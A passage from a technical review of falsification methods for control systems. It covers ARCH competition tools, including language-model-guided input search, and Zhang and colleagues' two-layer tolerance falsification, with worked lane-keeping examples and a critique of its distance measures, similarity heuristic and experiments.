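The falsification category of the annual ARCH competition compares such tools on shared benchmarks. Each tool makes ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The teams run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused violations. Khandait and colleagues then check independently that each input lies within the permitted range, that the run violates the requirement, and that the reported ρ is correct. The average number of simulations counts only successful attempts, so a tool that succeeds only once, by luck, can appear to need few simulations.

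Eight tools took part in 2026. Two of them, CRLFal and GLLMPro, were new. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro gets inputs from a large language model. FReaK, which had the best results on most requirements in 2025, did not take part.

CRLFal improves on the reward of Akazaki and colleagues by estimating, at each step, how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation of the formula. Its reported results cover 16 requirements, ten for the automatic transmission and six for a line of five cars. With at most 100 simulations per attempt, it broke 15 of them in every attempt and the other in eight of ten attempts. On the three engine-speed requirements where ForeSee averaged 108, 252 and 149 simulations, CRLFal averaged 34, 53 and 35. It has no submitted results for the benchmarks with neural-network controllers.

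Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. The tools attempted different sets of requirements, and some needed tuning for each one. ATheNA's developers, for instance, wrote their scores after reverse-engineering the benchmark models, which an engineer might not have time to do for an unfamiliar system. Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser shared its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, so its results understate what it could do with a full budget for each.

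### Asking a language model for the next input

A numerical optimiser treats the inputs as ten numbered dimensions, so it has no basis for preferring one value to another before the first simulation. LLM-Falsifier, the tool of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, instead uses a language model, which can guess from the names "throttle" and "brake" what will make a car go fast. The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts, each with its ρ, samples of the output signal and the signal's value at the critical time. The model returns one new input vector, the simulator runs it, and the cycle repeats until ρ is negative.

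LLM-Falsifier, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, when compared with the 2025 competition results. It broke six of them at the first simulation in all ten runs. One of the six was the speed limit of 120, which FReaK had needed about five simulations to break.

Tests with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, show how much the names help. When the prompt gave only numbered dimensions and past values of ρ, the model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt included the names and the formula, the model needed 1.4 simulations and never failed. However, the benchmarks have been public for years, so the models' training data may also have included them.

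Signal names help less with gears. The name "gear" does not indicate the engine speed at which the gearbox shifts. With either GPT-5 model, LLM-Falsifier never broke the requirements that first gear and fourth gear must each hold for 2.5 seconds. With a smaller open-source model, gpt-oss-20b, it broke the fourth-gear requirement in one run of ten. GLLMPro broke the fourth-gear requirement with step inputs, but it needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 48 for random sampling.

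The method uses fewer simulations but doesn't necessarily save time or money. On the transmission benchmark, each cycle with GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds on average, and the experiments cost about $100 in total. To limit the cost, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped each run after 100 simulations instead of 1,500, so the success rates for some requirements may be underestimates.

### Results on neural-network controllers

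Two of the competition's benchmarks have neural controllers, which makes them the closest to the systems that Zhang and colleagues study. In the first, a network holds a magnet at a chosen height above a coil, and the search varies that height. Under the requirement NN, whenever the magnet is too far from the chosen height, it must return to within a small tolerance in 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. NNβ is the same with a wider tolerance, so it is harder to violate. NNx prescribes the magnet's path during the first 3 seconds. In the second benchmark, SC, a recurrent network controls a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

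The table shows how many of ten attempts found a violation, with the average number of simulations in brackets. A dash means no result is available.

| | ForeSee (2026) | GLLMPro (2026) | FReaK (2025) | LLM-Falsifier | FalConN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input shape | Team's choice | Fixed steps | Team's choice | Team's choice | Free steps |
| Simulation limit | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 100 | 10 |
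| NN | 10 (73) | 10 (158) | 10 (2) | 1 (97) | 10 (3) |
| NNβ | 9 (326) | 10 (170) | 10 (31) | 0 | 10 (2.4) |
| NNx | 0 | – | 10 (192) | 10 (1) | 6 (4.8) |
| SC | 0 | – | 10 (45) | 0 | – |

LLM-Falsifier broke NN only once, while random sampling broke it in all ten attempts, after 39 simulations on average. At that rate, random sampling would succeed within the 100-simulation cap about 93% of the time, so the cap cannot explain why the language model did worse. Whether a run violates NN depends on how fast the magnet settles after each change, which the signal names don't indicate. The cap may matter more for NNβ, since GLLMPro needed 170 simulations on average to break it, though with a different input shape.

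The names do not explain the success on NNx either, because GPT-5 nano broke it at the first simulation in every run even when the prompt gave only numbered dimensions. Perhaps language models tend to propose round or extreme numbers, and one such choice happens to work.

FalConN's low figures call for some caution. The 2026 rules require jumps in the chosen height to be at least 3 seconds apart when teams pick the input shape. Kötz and colleagues let the height change freely, which made their task easier than the one the other tools faced. Their violations of NN and NNβ come from changing the height so often that the magnet has no time to settle, and an engineer would have to ask whether anyone will ever operate the magnet that way. The same question applies to every counterexample, because a search can use any input in its permitted range.

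FReaK needed more simulations under stricter limits on the input. When the 2025 rules allowed exactly three constant heights per run, its average rose from 2 simulations to 37 on NN and from 31 to 534 on NNβ.

### What a failed search leaves open

One run with a negative ρ proves that the system in the simulator can violate the requirement. This holds however the search found the input and however inaccurate its surrogate was, provided that the tool runs the input in the real simulator and evaluates ρ correctly. Tools can get the evaluation wrong. For example, FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state model of the system, samples signals only at discrete times and can miss what happens between them, so the competition's check did not confirm some of the violations FalCAuN reported.

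A search that finds no violation does not prove that the requirement holds, however large the search budget. Neither LLM-Falsifier nor any entrant in the 2026 competition broke SC, which requires a condenser's pressure to stay within limits, but FReaK had broken it in every attempt in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. No entrant broke SB2, a synthetic benchmark, in 2025 or 2026, and these results do not show whether its requirement holds or the tools are too weak.

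Akazaki and colleagues suggest that an unsuccessful search is still some evidence that a system is correct. This seems reasonable when the same tool has found violations in similar systems, but the strength of the evidence is hard to quantify because the runs are not a random sample. When an analyst uses falsification to test a deviation δ, a weak search can make the controller's tolerance look larger than it is, but never smaller.

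## Finding the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement

Tolerance falsification extends the search for a bad run to the system's parameters. It looks for a parameter setting δ, within an estimate Δ̂ of the tolerance, under which at least one run violates the requirement.

Zhang and colleagues judge each setting by its worst run, whose robustness value they write as

Γ(M^δ, π, φ) = min{ρ(φ, s_σ, 0) : σ ∈ L(M^δ‖π)}.

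If Γ is negative, δ lies outside the tolerance. Tolerance falsification then becomes the problem

minimise Γ(M^δ, π, φ) over δ in Δ̂,

and any δ with a negative value refutes the estimate. The minimum version looks for the violating deviation closest to the nominal setting:

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ over δ in Δ̂, subject to Γ(M^δ, π, φ) < 0.

The constructed lane example shows how different the two answers can be. Let e = 1 − b be the share of steering strength that the car has lost, keep the drift nominal, and suppose the estimate is that the car tolerates any e from 0 to 0.5. Minimising Γ leads to e = 0.5, where the car is still 51 centimetres from the middle of its lane at step 3. The minimum version leads to a loss just above 8%, where the tolerance ends. (Strictly speaking, it has no solution. At the boundary itself ρ is 0, which counts as satisfied, and any violating loss above the boundary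 can shrink a little further. In practice a search stops slightly outside.)

An exact answer to the minimum problem would also describe part of the tolerance. If the nearest violation in Δ̂ is at distance r, every setting in Δ̂ closer than r passes. For the lane example with both drift and steering free to vary, r is about 0.050. This single guaranteed radius is much like resilience, but it leaves out any tolerated settings further away. The radius is zero if any run fails in the nominal system, as happens with Gaussian pushes under strict satisfaction.

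### The case for small deviations

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for preferring small deviations. Small deviations are more likely to occur. Designers rarely intend a controller to handle arbitrarily large changes, so they learn little from a failure far from the nominal setting. Improving a controller is also expensive, so designers should address the most likely failures first. The argument holds only if likelihood falls with distance from the nominal setting, the chosen measure of distance reflects this, and fixing a near violation does more good than fixing a far one.

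Likelihood often falls with distance because manufacturing errors tend to cluster around a target, but that target may not be the simulator's nominal value. Suppose the steering strengths in a fleet follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If their average is 1, as the designer assumed, about 5% of the cars have lost more than 8% of their steering strength and violate the requirement. If the average is actually 0.95, about 27% of the cars do. The nearest violation is the same in both cases because the search measures distance from δ₀, even when the fleet's average is different.

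Some changes also come in jumps. A car with two steering motors may lose half its steering strength when one fails, so b = 0.5 could be more common on the road than b = 0.8.

Even when the bell curve is centred correctly, the nearest violation may not be the most likely way to fail. For example, a controller might fail when b is between 0.919 and 0.920, and again whenever b is below 0.90. If b has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about 0.2% of cars fall in the first range and 2.3% in the second. A search for the smallest deviation would report the first range.

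The minimum problem doesn't account for how badly the requirement is broken, since its constraint requires only that Γ be negative. With a steering loss of 8.1%, the car exceeds its 10-centimetre limit by 0.4 millimetres. With a loss of 50%, it exceeds the limit by 41 centimetres, about a thousand times as much. If harm is proportional to the excess, the larger loss deserves more attention as long as it is more than about a thousandth as likely as the smaller one.

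When an attacker chooses the parameters, the likelihood of a deviation no longer matters. If the attacker has to tamper with hardware and larger changes take more work, the smallest violating deviation is still important, but the distance should measure the attacker's effort. If the multiplier is a number in the car's software, setting it to 0.5 is as easy as setting it to 0.92. It is then better to minimise Γ, which means searching for the worst damage the attacker can cause.

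The preference for small deviations seems well suited to calibration errors and gradual wear around a carefully measured nominal value. For a motor failure, an engineer can instead set b to 0.5 and run an ordinary falsifier.

### Measuring the distance

CarRun's nominal turn multiplier is 20 and its speed multiplier is 0.5, so an unscaled distance would depend almost entirely on the turn multiplier. Zhang and colleagues therefore normalise the parameters and measure the straight-line distance (the l2 norm) from the nominal setting. For the setting [16.566, 0.409], where both multipliers are 17% to 18% below nominal, they report a distance of 0.190. Their published distances fit dividing changes in the turn multiplier by 30 and changes in the speed multiplier by 0.6, which are presumably the widths of the ranges they searched.

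If each deviation is scaled by its parameter's range, the nearest violation depends partly on how wide the engineer makes those ranges. In the lane example, equal ranges for a and b put the nearest violation at a ≈ 1.239 and b ≈ 0.969. If the range for b is twice as wide as the range for a, changes in b count half as much, and the nearest violation moves to a ≈ 1.218 and b ≈ 0.942, even though the car and controller are the same.

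The smallest deviation also depends on the choice of norm. In the lane example, under the l1 norm, which adds up the changes in all the parameters, it changes only the drift, by 5.3%. Under the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change, it changes both parameters by the same amount, about 0.036.

Dividing each change by the parameter's standard deviation, rather than by the width of a search range, ties the distance to likelihood. Parameters that vary together need a further correction. A faster car covers more ground in each time step, for example, so both its drift and its response to steering may be stronger. The covariance-weighted distance, also called the Mahalanobis distance, allows for this:

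d(δ) = √((δ − δ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (δ − δ₀)),

where the matrix Σ contains the variances of the parameters and the covariances between them. A value of 2 means that the setting is as unusual as one two standard deviations from the average in a single parameter's bell curve. The next table applies it to the lane example, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both a and b.

| Correlation between a and b | Nearest violation (a, b) | Weighted distance | Share of cars that fail |
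|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.236, 0.965 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 0 | 1.239, 0.969 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1.290, 1.032 | 2.87 | 0.2% |

With a correlation of 0.9, the nearest violation has slightly stronger steering, not weaker. By the plain distance, it is almost twice as far away as the violation in the row above, yet it is more than twice as likely. The weighted distance determines the failure rate here because the parameters follow a bell curve and the nearby edge of the tolerance is a straight line. If the edge were curved, the weighted distance would be only a guide to the failure rate. Calculating the weighted distance also requires data on how the parameters vary across many real cars, which a team working only in simulation will not have.

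In the 2023 version of the research, Zhang and colleagues point out another fault in their measure. If the cart's mass and the force of each push both increase, the cart-pole system may move much as before, even though the l2 distance is large. Similarly, the car in the lane example follows its nominal path at a = b = 2. As future work, Zhang and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance, which compares the systems' behaviour instead of their parameters. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

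When nothing is random, the Wasserstein distance between two next positions is the gap between them. With the controller steering, that gap is zero at a = b = 2. When there is noise, the Wasserstein distance is less sensitive to small deviations than total variation is. For a car one metre from the middle with Gaussian pushes, a 1% loss of steering strength produces a total variation of 0.31 but a Wasserstein distance of only 0.008 metres.

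This solves the cart-pole problem, but the distance no longer reflects how likely a deviation is. The car moves in the same way at every setting on the edge of the tolerance where c = 0.464, so all these settings count as equally close to nominal. They include a ≈ 2 and b ≈ 1.92, though few cars will ever have that much drift and steering. The result also depends on whether the comparison includes the controller. If the wheels stay straight, a car at x = 1 moves to 2 when a = b = 2, but to 1.2 in the nominal system.

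### Why adding distance to ρ fails

The minimum problem seeks both a small deviation and a low Γ, but these aims conflict because a smaller deviation usually means a higher Γ. A simple shortcut is to add the size of the deviation to Γ and give the sum to an existing falsifier. Zhang and colleagues use this one-layer search as the baseline for their own method.

In the lane example, with only the steering loss e varying, the sum is

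ρ + λe = 0.1 − (0.4 + 0.8e)³ + λe,

where λ is the weight on distance. The second derivative is −3.84(0.4 + 0.8e), which is negative throughout the range, so the curve is concave and its minimum is always at one of the two ends. The table gives the sum at both ends and at the boundary of the tolerance.

| λ | e = 0 (nominal) | e = 0.08 (boundary) | e = 0.5 (farthest) | The search picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
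| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.040 | −0.162 | The farthest violation |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.038 | The nominal system |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.588 | The nominal system |

As λ rises past about 0.896, the best point switches from the farthest violation to the nominal system, and no weight makes the boundary the best point. The choice of units can also change the result. If e is divided by the width of its range and the sum gives both terms equal weight, λ is 2 and the search returns the nominal system, which meets the requirement. If the requirement then measures the car's position in centimetres instead of metres, ρ becomes a hundred times as large and the same search returns the farthest violation.

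A differently shaped ρ could put the minimum in the middle, but only where the slope of ρ equals −λ, a point with no particular connection to ρ = 0. Zhang and colleagues describe the same fault in their experiments: a small deviation that barely violates the requirement gets a worse total than a larger one that violates it badly. A one-layer search can still record a near violation if it happens to simulate one on its way to another point.

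The fault lies in this particular sum, though, and not in using a single objective. Consider

e + K·max(ρ, 0),

which penalises a setting for satisfying the requirement and gives no credit for violating it deeply. For any K above about 2.2, the minimum in the lane example is at the boundary. With K = 10, the value is 0.36 at the nominal setting, 0.08 at the boundary and 0.5 at the far end.

The minimum problem doesn't strictly need two layers either. A setting fails if any of its runs fails, so a tool could search settings and runs together for the nearest pair with a negative ρ, using a penalty of this kind. Zhang and colleagues separate the two searches for practical reasons. Because ρ has many local minima, they argue that a joint search would settle into one without exploring widely. Separate layers also let them score deviations in ways that would make no sense for individual runs, and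 swap in a different falsifier or optimiser in either layer.

### The two-layer algorithm

In the two-layer algorithm, an upper search proposes settings, and for each one a lower search looks for a violating run. The inputs are the system, the policy π, the requirement φ, the estimate Δ̂ and a scoring function f. The steps are as follows:

1. Start with no best deviation, and choose a first batch of settings X from Δ̂. The 2023 version chooses them at random.
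2. Take a setting δ from the batch and adjust the simulator's parameters to match, which creates the system M^δ.
3. Run a falsifier on M^δ. It varies the starting state or the inputs and returns γ, the lowest ρ it has found.
4. Compute the score v = f(δ, γ) and store it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the rest of the batch, then update the best deviation found so far.
6. Use the scores to choose the next batch, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

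Zhang and colleagues allow 100 settings in the upper layer and 100 simulations per setting in the lower layer, or 10,000 simulations per run of the algorithm.

The description leaves the score f fairly open. According to the 2024 paper, it reflects whether a setting causes a violation and how close the setting is to nominal. The 2023 version by Zhang and colleagues uses either of the two optimisation problems as the score. Neither version gives a rule for turning the constraint in the minimum problem into a number, which an optimiser needs to rank a setting that passes against one that fails.

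The penalty from the lane example is one possibility. Suppose each step now brings a push of up to 0.02 metres in either direction, so that the lower layer has something to search for. If the lower search finds the worst pushes each time, three settings might produce these results.

| Steering loss e | γ | v = e + 10·max(γ, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | −0.0038 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | −0.0179 | 0.050 |

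The best deviation so far is 0.02, the smallest tested that violates the requirement. A deviation of 0.01 has the lowest score but meets the requirement, so step 5 must accept only settings that violate it. Step 6 can use all the scores to choose the next batch, which here falls between 0.01 and 0.02. The true boundary is in that range, at about 0.011.

An ordinary falsifier stops at its first violation, but in the 2023 version Zhang and colleagues let the lower search continue searching for the lowest ρ, to direct the upper search to regions where violations are more likely. This makes good sense for minimising Γ. It is less clearly worthwhile for the minimum version, because the deepest violations tend to occur at larger deviations. The penalty above treats every negative γ the same, so the lower search could stop at the first violation and leave more simulations for settings that are hard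 to break.

### How CMA-ES chooses the next batch

Both layers use CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. In the upper layer its candidates are settings δ, and in the lower layer they are starting states or inputs. It keeps a multidimensional bell curve over the search space, described by a mean m, a step size s and a covariance matrix C that gives the curve its shape. Each round, or generation, has four parts:

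1. Draw a batch of candidates from the bell curve with mean m and covariance s²C.
2. Rank them by score.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the better half, with the largest weights on the best candidates.
4. Adjust C so that the curve stretches in the directions that led to good candidates. Increase s if recent moves of the mean point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

When both a and b vary in the lane example, the edge of the tolerance is a slanted line. The score changes faster across this line than along it, so the bell curve should gradually become a narrow ellipse along the edge, centred near the edge's closest point to nominal.

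CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change its search. When all the scores are equal, the ranking gives it no guidance on where to search next. Zhang and colleagues saw something close to this with a classical controller for the cart-pole. The controller's worst-case ρ stayed at the highest level across most of the range and then dropped abruptly at the boundary. CMA-ES had trouble converging there and did not outperform random sampling.

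They chose CMA-ES because it is widely used and did better than other evolutionary methods in preliminary tests. They also built in NSGA-II as an alternative, which keeps a set of trade-offs between several aims instead of merging them into one score. It seems suited to a problem with two conflicting aims, but they report no detailed results for it.

A budget of 100 settings is small for a method like CMA-ES, which must learn the covariance matrix C while it searches. With two parameters, the usual default batch size is 6, which allows about 16 generations to learn the 3 separate entries of C. With four parameters, the batch size is 8, which allows about 12 generations to learn 10 entries.

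### The reported minimum is an upper bound

The method's main weakness is that the lower layer's search can miss a violation. The algorithm then marks a bad setting as tolerated and moves on, usually to larger deviations. The upper layer can also fail to propose the nearest violating setting, which also makes the reported distance too large. Apart from mistakes in computing ρ, every reported violation is real, so the true minimum is at or below the reported one. A reported distance of 0.16 therefore means that the safe radius is at most 0.16, not that the controller is safe up to that distance.

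The lane example with pushes of up to 0.02 metres shows how large the error can be. The worst disturbance is three full-strength pushes in the same direction. Suppose the upper search is perfect, but the lower search finds only part of this disturbance.

| Strength of the pushes the lower search finds | Smallest violating steering loss it can report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 0% | 8.0% |

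Random runs rarely find the right pushes near the boundary. With a steering loss of 2%, only about 1 random run in 515 violates the requirement, so a lower layer making 100 random runs would miss the violation 82% of the time. A search guided by ρ would do much better here because ρ falls steadily, but ρ may not fall as steadily for a neural controller.

Violations just outside the tolerance are typically the rarest and shallowest, so the lower search is least reliable where the minimum lies. The simulation budget must therefore be split between testing more settings and labeling each one more accurately. A budget of 10,000 simulations could cover 1,000 settings with 10 simulations each, which would let the upper search examine the boundary more finely but mislabel more of the settings there. Running 1,000 simulations on each of 10 settings would give better labels, but the upper search would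 make little progress.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 version that the lower search may not reliably find the minimum ρ, so they give it the same configuration and budget for every problem. This makes it fairer to compare upper-layer methods on one system, but it doesn't remove the bias. Two controllers still aren't comparable, because a controller whose bad runs are harder to find will appear more tolerant than it is.

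Their 2023 results show how much the smallest deviation found can vary. They ran the two-layer search with CMA-ES three times on each problem, first with two adjustable parameters and then with three or four where the system had that many. These are the smallest violating distances from each run.

| System and controller | Two parameters | More parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, learned | 0.30, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.28, 0.31, 0.27 (four) |
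| Cart-pole, classical | 0.42, 0.44, 0.43 | none, 0.60, 0.38 (four) |
| Lunar lander, learned | 0.08, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.03 (three) |
| CarCircle, learned | 0.16, 0.10, 0.16 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.17 (three) |
| Cruise control, learned | 0.13, 0.11, 0.17 | 0.18, 0.09, 0.13 (three) |

For the classical cart-pole controller with four parameters, one run of the search found no violation and another found a violation at 0.38. An engineer who ran the search only once could have concluded that the controller tolerated the entire range.

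A better search can show that an earlier answer was too high. With two parameters, CMA-ES found no violation below 0.28 for the learned cart-pole controller, but random sampling found one at 0.26. Comparing searches with different numbers of parameters provides another check, because adding a parameter cannot raise the true minimum. The new parameter can stay at its nominal value. For CarCircle, however, the smallest distance found was 0.10 with two parameters and 0.12 with three. If the larger search range contains the smaller one, the three-parameter runs must have missed the nearest violation.

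Adding parameters makes the space near the nominal setting harder to cover. Suppose each parameter has a range of width 1 centered on its nominal value. Of 100 random settings, about 25 fall within a distance of 0.28 of the nominal setting with two parameters, but only about 3 with four. Within a distance of 0.1, the figures are about 3 and 0.05. CMA-ES covers this space better than random sampling because it concentrates its candidates, but it has to find the right area first.

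More computing would help, but it is not always feasible. Zhang and colleagues left out a lane-keeping system because its simulations took too long. An improvement that needs less computation is to take the best violation found and test the setting halfway between it and δ₀, with a larger lower-layer budget. If that setting also fails, the upper bound halves. If it seems to pass, the engineer can test the midpoint between it and the violation. Five such tests narrow the position of the boundary along that line to about 3% of the original distance, if the lower-layer search labels each point correctly.

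When the search finds no violation, it gives no upper bound on the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement. This happened in the 2023 experiments with an engine controller that regulates the mixture of air and fuel. Random sampling, CMA-ES and a 20 × 20 grid search all found no violation for either the classical or the learned version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system is always robust within the parameter range that Toyota specified. For each version, the only evidence is that a lower-level search failed to find a violation at about 1,000 settings.

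## The trajectory-similarity heuristic and the experiments on six systems

The upper layer of the two-layer search uses the lowest ρ found at earlier settings to choose the next ones. When two settings have almost the same ρ, this value gives little basis for choosing between them. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also measure how much the system's worst run changes when its parameters change.

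### Comparing the worst runs

For each deviation δ, the lower layer already returns the run with the lowest ρ it could find. Let Tr_δ be the states along that run, written as one long list of numbers, and let Tr_δ₀ be the same for the worst run in the nominal system. The heuristic is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

dist(δ) = (Tr_δ · Tr_δ₀) / (‖Tr_δ‖ ‖Tr_δ₀‖)

The value is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Despite its name, dist is larger when the runs are more alike. Zhang and colleagues add dist to the lowest ρ when they score a setting. Low scores are better, so the search favours settings whose worst run is least like the nominal one. This adds little computation, because the worst nominal run has to be found only once.

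The heuristic assumes that a policy overfits to the system it was trained in. Its worst run should change little under small deviations from the training setting and increasingly more as the deviations grow.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two deviations in CarRun, the simulated car on an avenue. The last column below is the sum of the two parts of the score.

| | Turn multiplier | Speed multiplier | Distance from nominal | Lowest ρ | Similarity | Sum |
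|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20.0 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| δ₁ | 16.566 | 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 | 1.030 |
| δ₂ | 15.136 | 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 | 1.120 |

The lower search found no violation of the car's requirement at either setting. δ₂ is very slightly more promising on ρ alone, but δ₁ is clearly ahead once similarity is included, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a violation is more likely in the direction of δ₁. They don't report what happens further along either direction, so the example illustrates how the score works but doesn't test whether it predicts violations.

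It also fits the premise rather loosely. The two settings are almost equally far from nominal, but their similarities differ clearly, so similarity doesn't depend on distance alone. The heuristic is useful only because of this difference, and overfitting doesn't explain why one direction changes the car's behaviour so much more than the other.

### Where similarity helps and where it misleads

The heuristic works well in one case of the constructed lane example. Suppose the car, which starts 1 metre from the middle, only has to stay within 1.1 metres of it for 10 steps. As long as the distance shrinks, the car is furthest from the middle at the start, so ρ is 0.1 whatever the steering strength. The requirement fails only when the steering has lost about 76% of its strength, and ρ does not show the change before then, but the similarity does. Over steps 0 to 3, the similarity falls from 1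 in the nominal system to 0.88 at a loss of 50% and 0.77 at a loss of 70%. It falls more slowly when the steering becomes stronger by the same amounts, so it also indicates which of the two violations is nearer.

The results are much less encouraging with the original requirement, which is to be within 10 centimetres of the middle at steps 3 to 10. The similarity again covers steps 0 to 3.

| Steering strength b | Similarity | ρ | Sum | Requirement |
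|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (nominal) | 1.000 | 0.036 | 1.036 | Met |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.015 | 1.014 | Met |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | −0.011 | 0.985 | Violated |
| 0.50 | 0.877 | −0.412 | 0.465 | Violated |
| 2.00 | 0.724 | 0.036 | 0.760 | Met |

At b = 2, the car crosses the middle at every step, so its run looks very different from the nominal one but is exactly as safe. At b = 0.9, the run is almost indistinguishable from the nominal one but violates the requirement. The sum nevertheless ranks b = 2 ahead of b = 0.9. A search that records violations separately would still report b = 0.9 if it tried that value, but the score would steer it toward other values. Adding the size of the deviation to the score correctly ranks b = 2 last, but then b = 0.9 scores worse than the nominal system, which is the same flaw as in the one-layer sum.

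The minimum search requires distinguishing between small deviations, but the similarity measure is least sensitive to them. Similarity is highest at the nominal setting, b = 1, so its slope there is zero. Between b = 1 and the edge of the tolerance at b = 0.92, it drops by only 0.003, while ρ drops by 0.036.

Cosine similarity also ignores scale. Deviations may change the starting state, so suppose the car starts 1.6 metres from the middle instead of 1. Every position is then 1.6 times the nominal one, and the similarity is exactly 1, but at step 3 the car is 10.24 centimetres from the middle, which is a violation.

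The similarity also depends on where positions are measured from. Measuring the lane positions from a kerb 5 metres to one side instead of from the middle raises the similarity at b = 2 from 0.72 to 0.998, because the constant 5 dominates every entry in both lists.

Using the worst run at each setting creates another difficulty. If the car may start 1 metre to either side of the middle, its two runs mirror each other and have the same ρ, so either can count as the worst, but their similarity is −1. If the lower search returned the left-hand run for the nominal system and the right-hand run for a nearby setting, the heuristic would indicate a drastic change where there was hardly any. Real systems have more state variables, which may reduce the effect, but tracks and avenues are often symmetrical. The formula also needs two lists of the same length, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how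 they handle runs that end early.

None of this rules out the heuristic as a rough guide. It does mean that the case for it has to come from experiments.

### The six systems and their controllers

Four of the six test systems have both a learned controller and a classical one, designed without learning. The 2023 version of the research compares the two.

| System | Simulator | Learned controller | Classical controller | What must always hold |
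|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | OpenAI Gym | DQN | PID | The pole's angle and the cart's distance from the origin are within limits |
| Lunar lander | OpenAI Gym | PPO | LQR | The tilt is within a limit, and the lander is close to its target as it descends |
| CarCircle | PyBullet | PPO variant | – | The car is between the two walls |
| CarRun | PyBullet | PPO variant | – | The car is between the two boundaries and below the speed limit |
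| Adaptive cruise control | Simulink | SAC | MPC | The gap to the vehicle ahead exceeds a safe distance |
| Water tank | Simulink | TD3 | PID | The water level is within a fixed margin of the target |

DQN estimates the long-term reward of each available action and picks the best, which suits a cart that can only be pushed left or right. SAC and TD3 are learning algorithms for continuous actions, such as acceleration. Among the classical methods, PID reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. LQR multiplies the state by fixed gains that are optimal for a linear model, and MPC uses a model to plan a short way ahead at every step.

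Zhang and colleagues produced the controllers for the cart-pole and the lander themselves. The controllers for CarRun and CarCircle come from the training method of Liu and colleagues, which is meant to make a policy withstand errors in its observations. The learned controllers for cruise control and the water tank come from a benchmark by Jiayang Song and colleagues.

All six requirements have the form "always". None contains "eventually" or a deadline, so the experiments do not cover requirements like stopping within 3 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues use to argue that rewards are not enough. The paper's main text includes the speed limit in CarRun's requirement, but its appendix mentions only the boundaries.

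The 2024 results table omits the controllers' names, but most can be identified from the 2023 results of Zhang and colleagues, which list each controller separately. In both versions, the plain two-layer search found 69 violations for the cart-pole, 74 for the lander, 22 for CarCircle and 43 for cruise control. In the 2023 results, these totals are for the learned controllers (DQN, PPO, the PPO variant and SAC) with two adjustable parameters. The matching totals strongly suggest that the 2024 table reuses those runs.

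CarRun has only one controller, but its total was 76 in 2023 and 68 in 2024, so the search was probably run again. The water tank's 2024 total matches neither controller's 2023 total. However, the 2024 result almost certainly refers to the learned controller, TD3, because its nearest violation was at 0.296, close to the 0.30 reported for TD3 in 2023 and far from the 0.06 reported for the classical controller.

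### How near the violations were

The main experiment compares the one-layer search, which adds distance to ρ, with the two-layer search, with and without the similarity. Each search ran three times per system, and each run used 10,000 simulations. The table shows the nearest violation found across the three runs. For comparison, it also includes 2023 results for a two-layer search whose upper layer chose settings at random.

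| System | One layer | Two layers, random (2023) | Two layers, CMA-ES | Two layers, CMA-ES and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.26 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.13 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.15 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | not possible | 0.15 | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.34 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

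The distances are upper bounds, and each system has its own scale, so the lander's 0.020 doesn't show that its controller is worse than the water tank's.

The plain two-layer search found a nearer violation than the one-layer search in every system where both found any. The margin was 0.041 for CarCircle, 0.030 for CarRun, 0.015 for the cart-pole and 0.003 for the water tank. In the lander, only the two-layer search found a violation. There is no comparison for cruise control because the tool used for it could not represent the parameters that had to vary. If the two methods were equally good, the two-layer search would do better in all five remaining systems only about 3% of the time.

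That is reasonable evidence that the two-layer method works better than this particular baseline, but weaker evidence that the second layer is the reason. For the four systems simulated in Python, the one-layer search also used a different optimiser, dual annealing, so the difference could come from either the optimiser or the extra layer. The water tank was the only system where both searches used CMA-ES, and there was almost no difference between them there.

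The random column helps to separate the two explanations. A two-layer search that picked its settings at random still did better than the one-layer search in four of the five systems, all but the water tank. So CMA-ES in the upper layer can't be the main source of the advantage. The main source must be either the separation into layers or the faulty sum that the one-layer search was minimising.

The lander results suggest that adding distance to ρ may have hampered the one-layer search. In 2023, 99 of 300 randomly chosen settings led to a violation, yet the one-layer search found none in 30,000 simulations. Perhaps the distance term kept the search close to the nominal setting, or the search rarely stayed at one setting long enough to find a bad run. A one-layer search that penalised satisfying settings instead of adding distance to ρ would have been a fairer comparison, but the experiments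 don't include one.

### Whether the similarity made a difference

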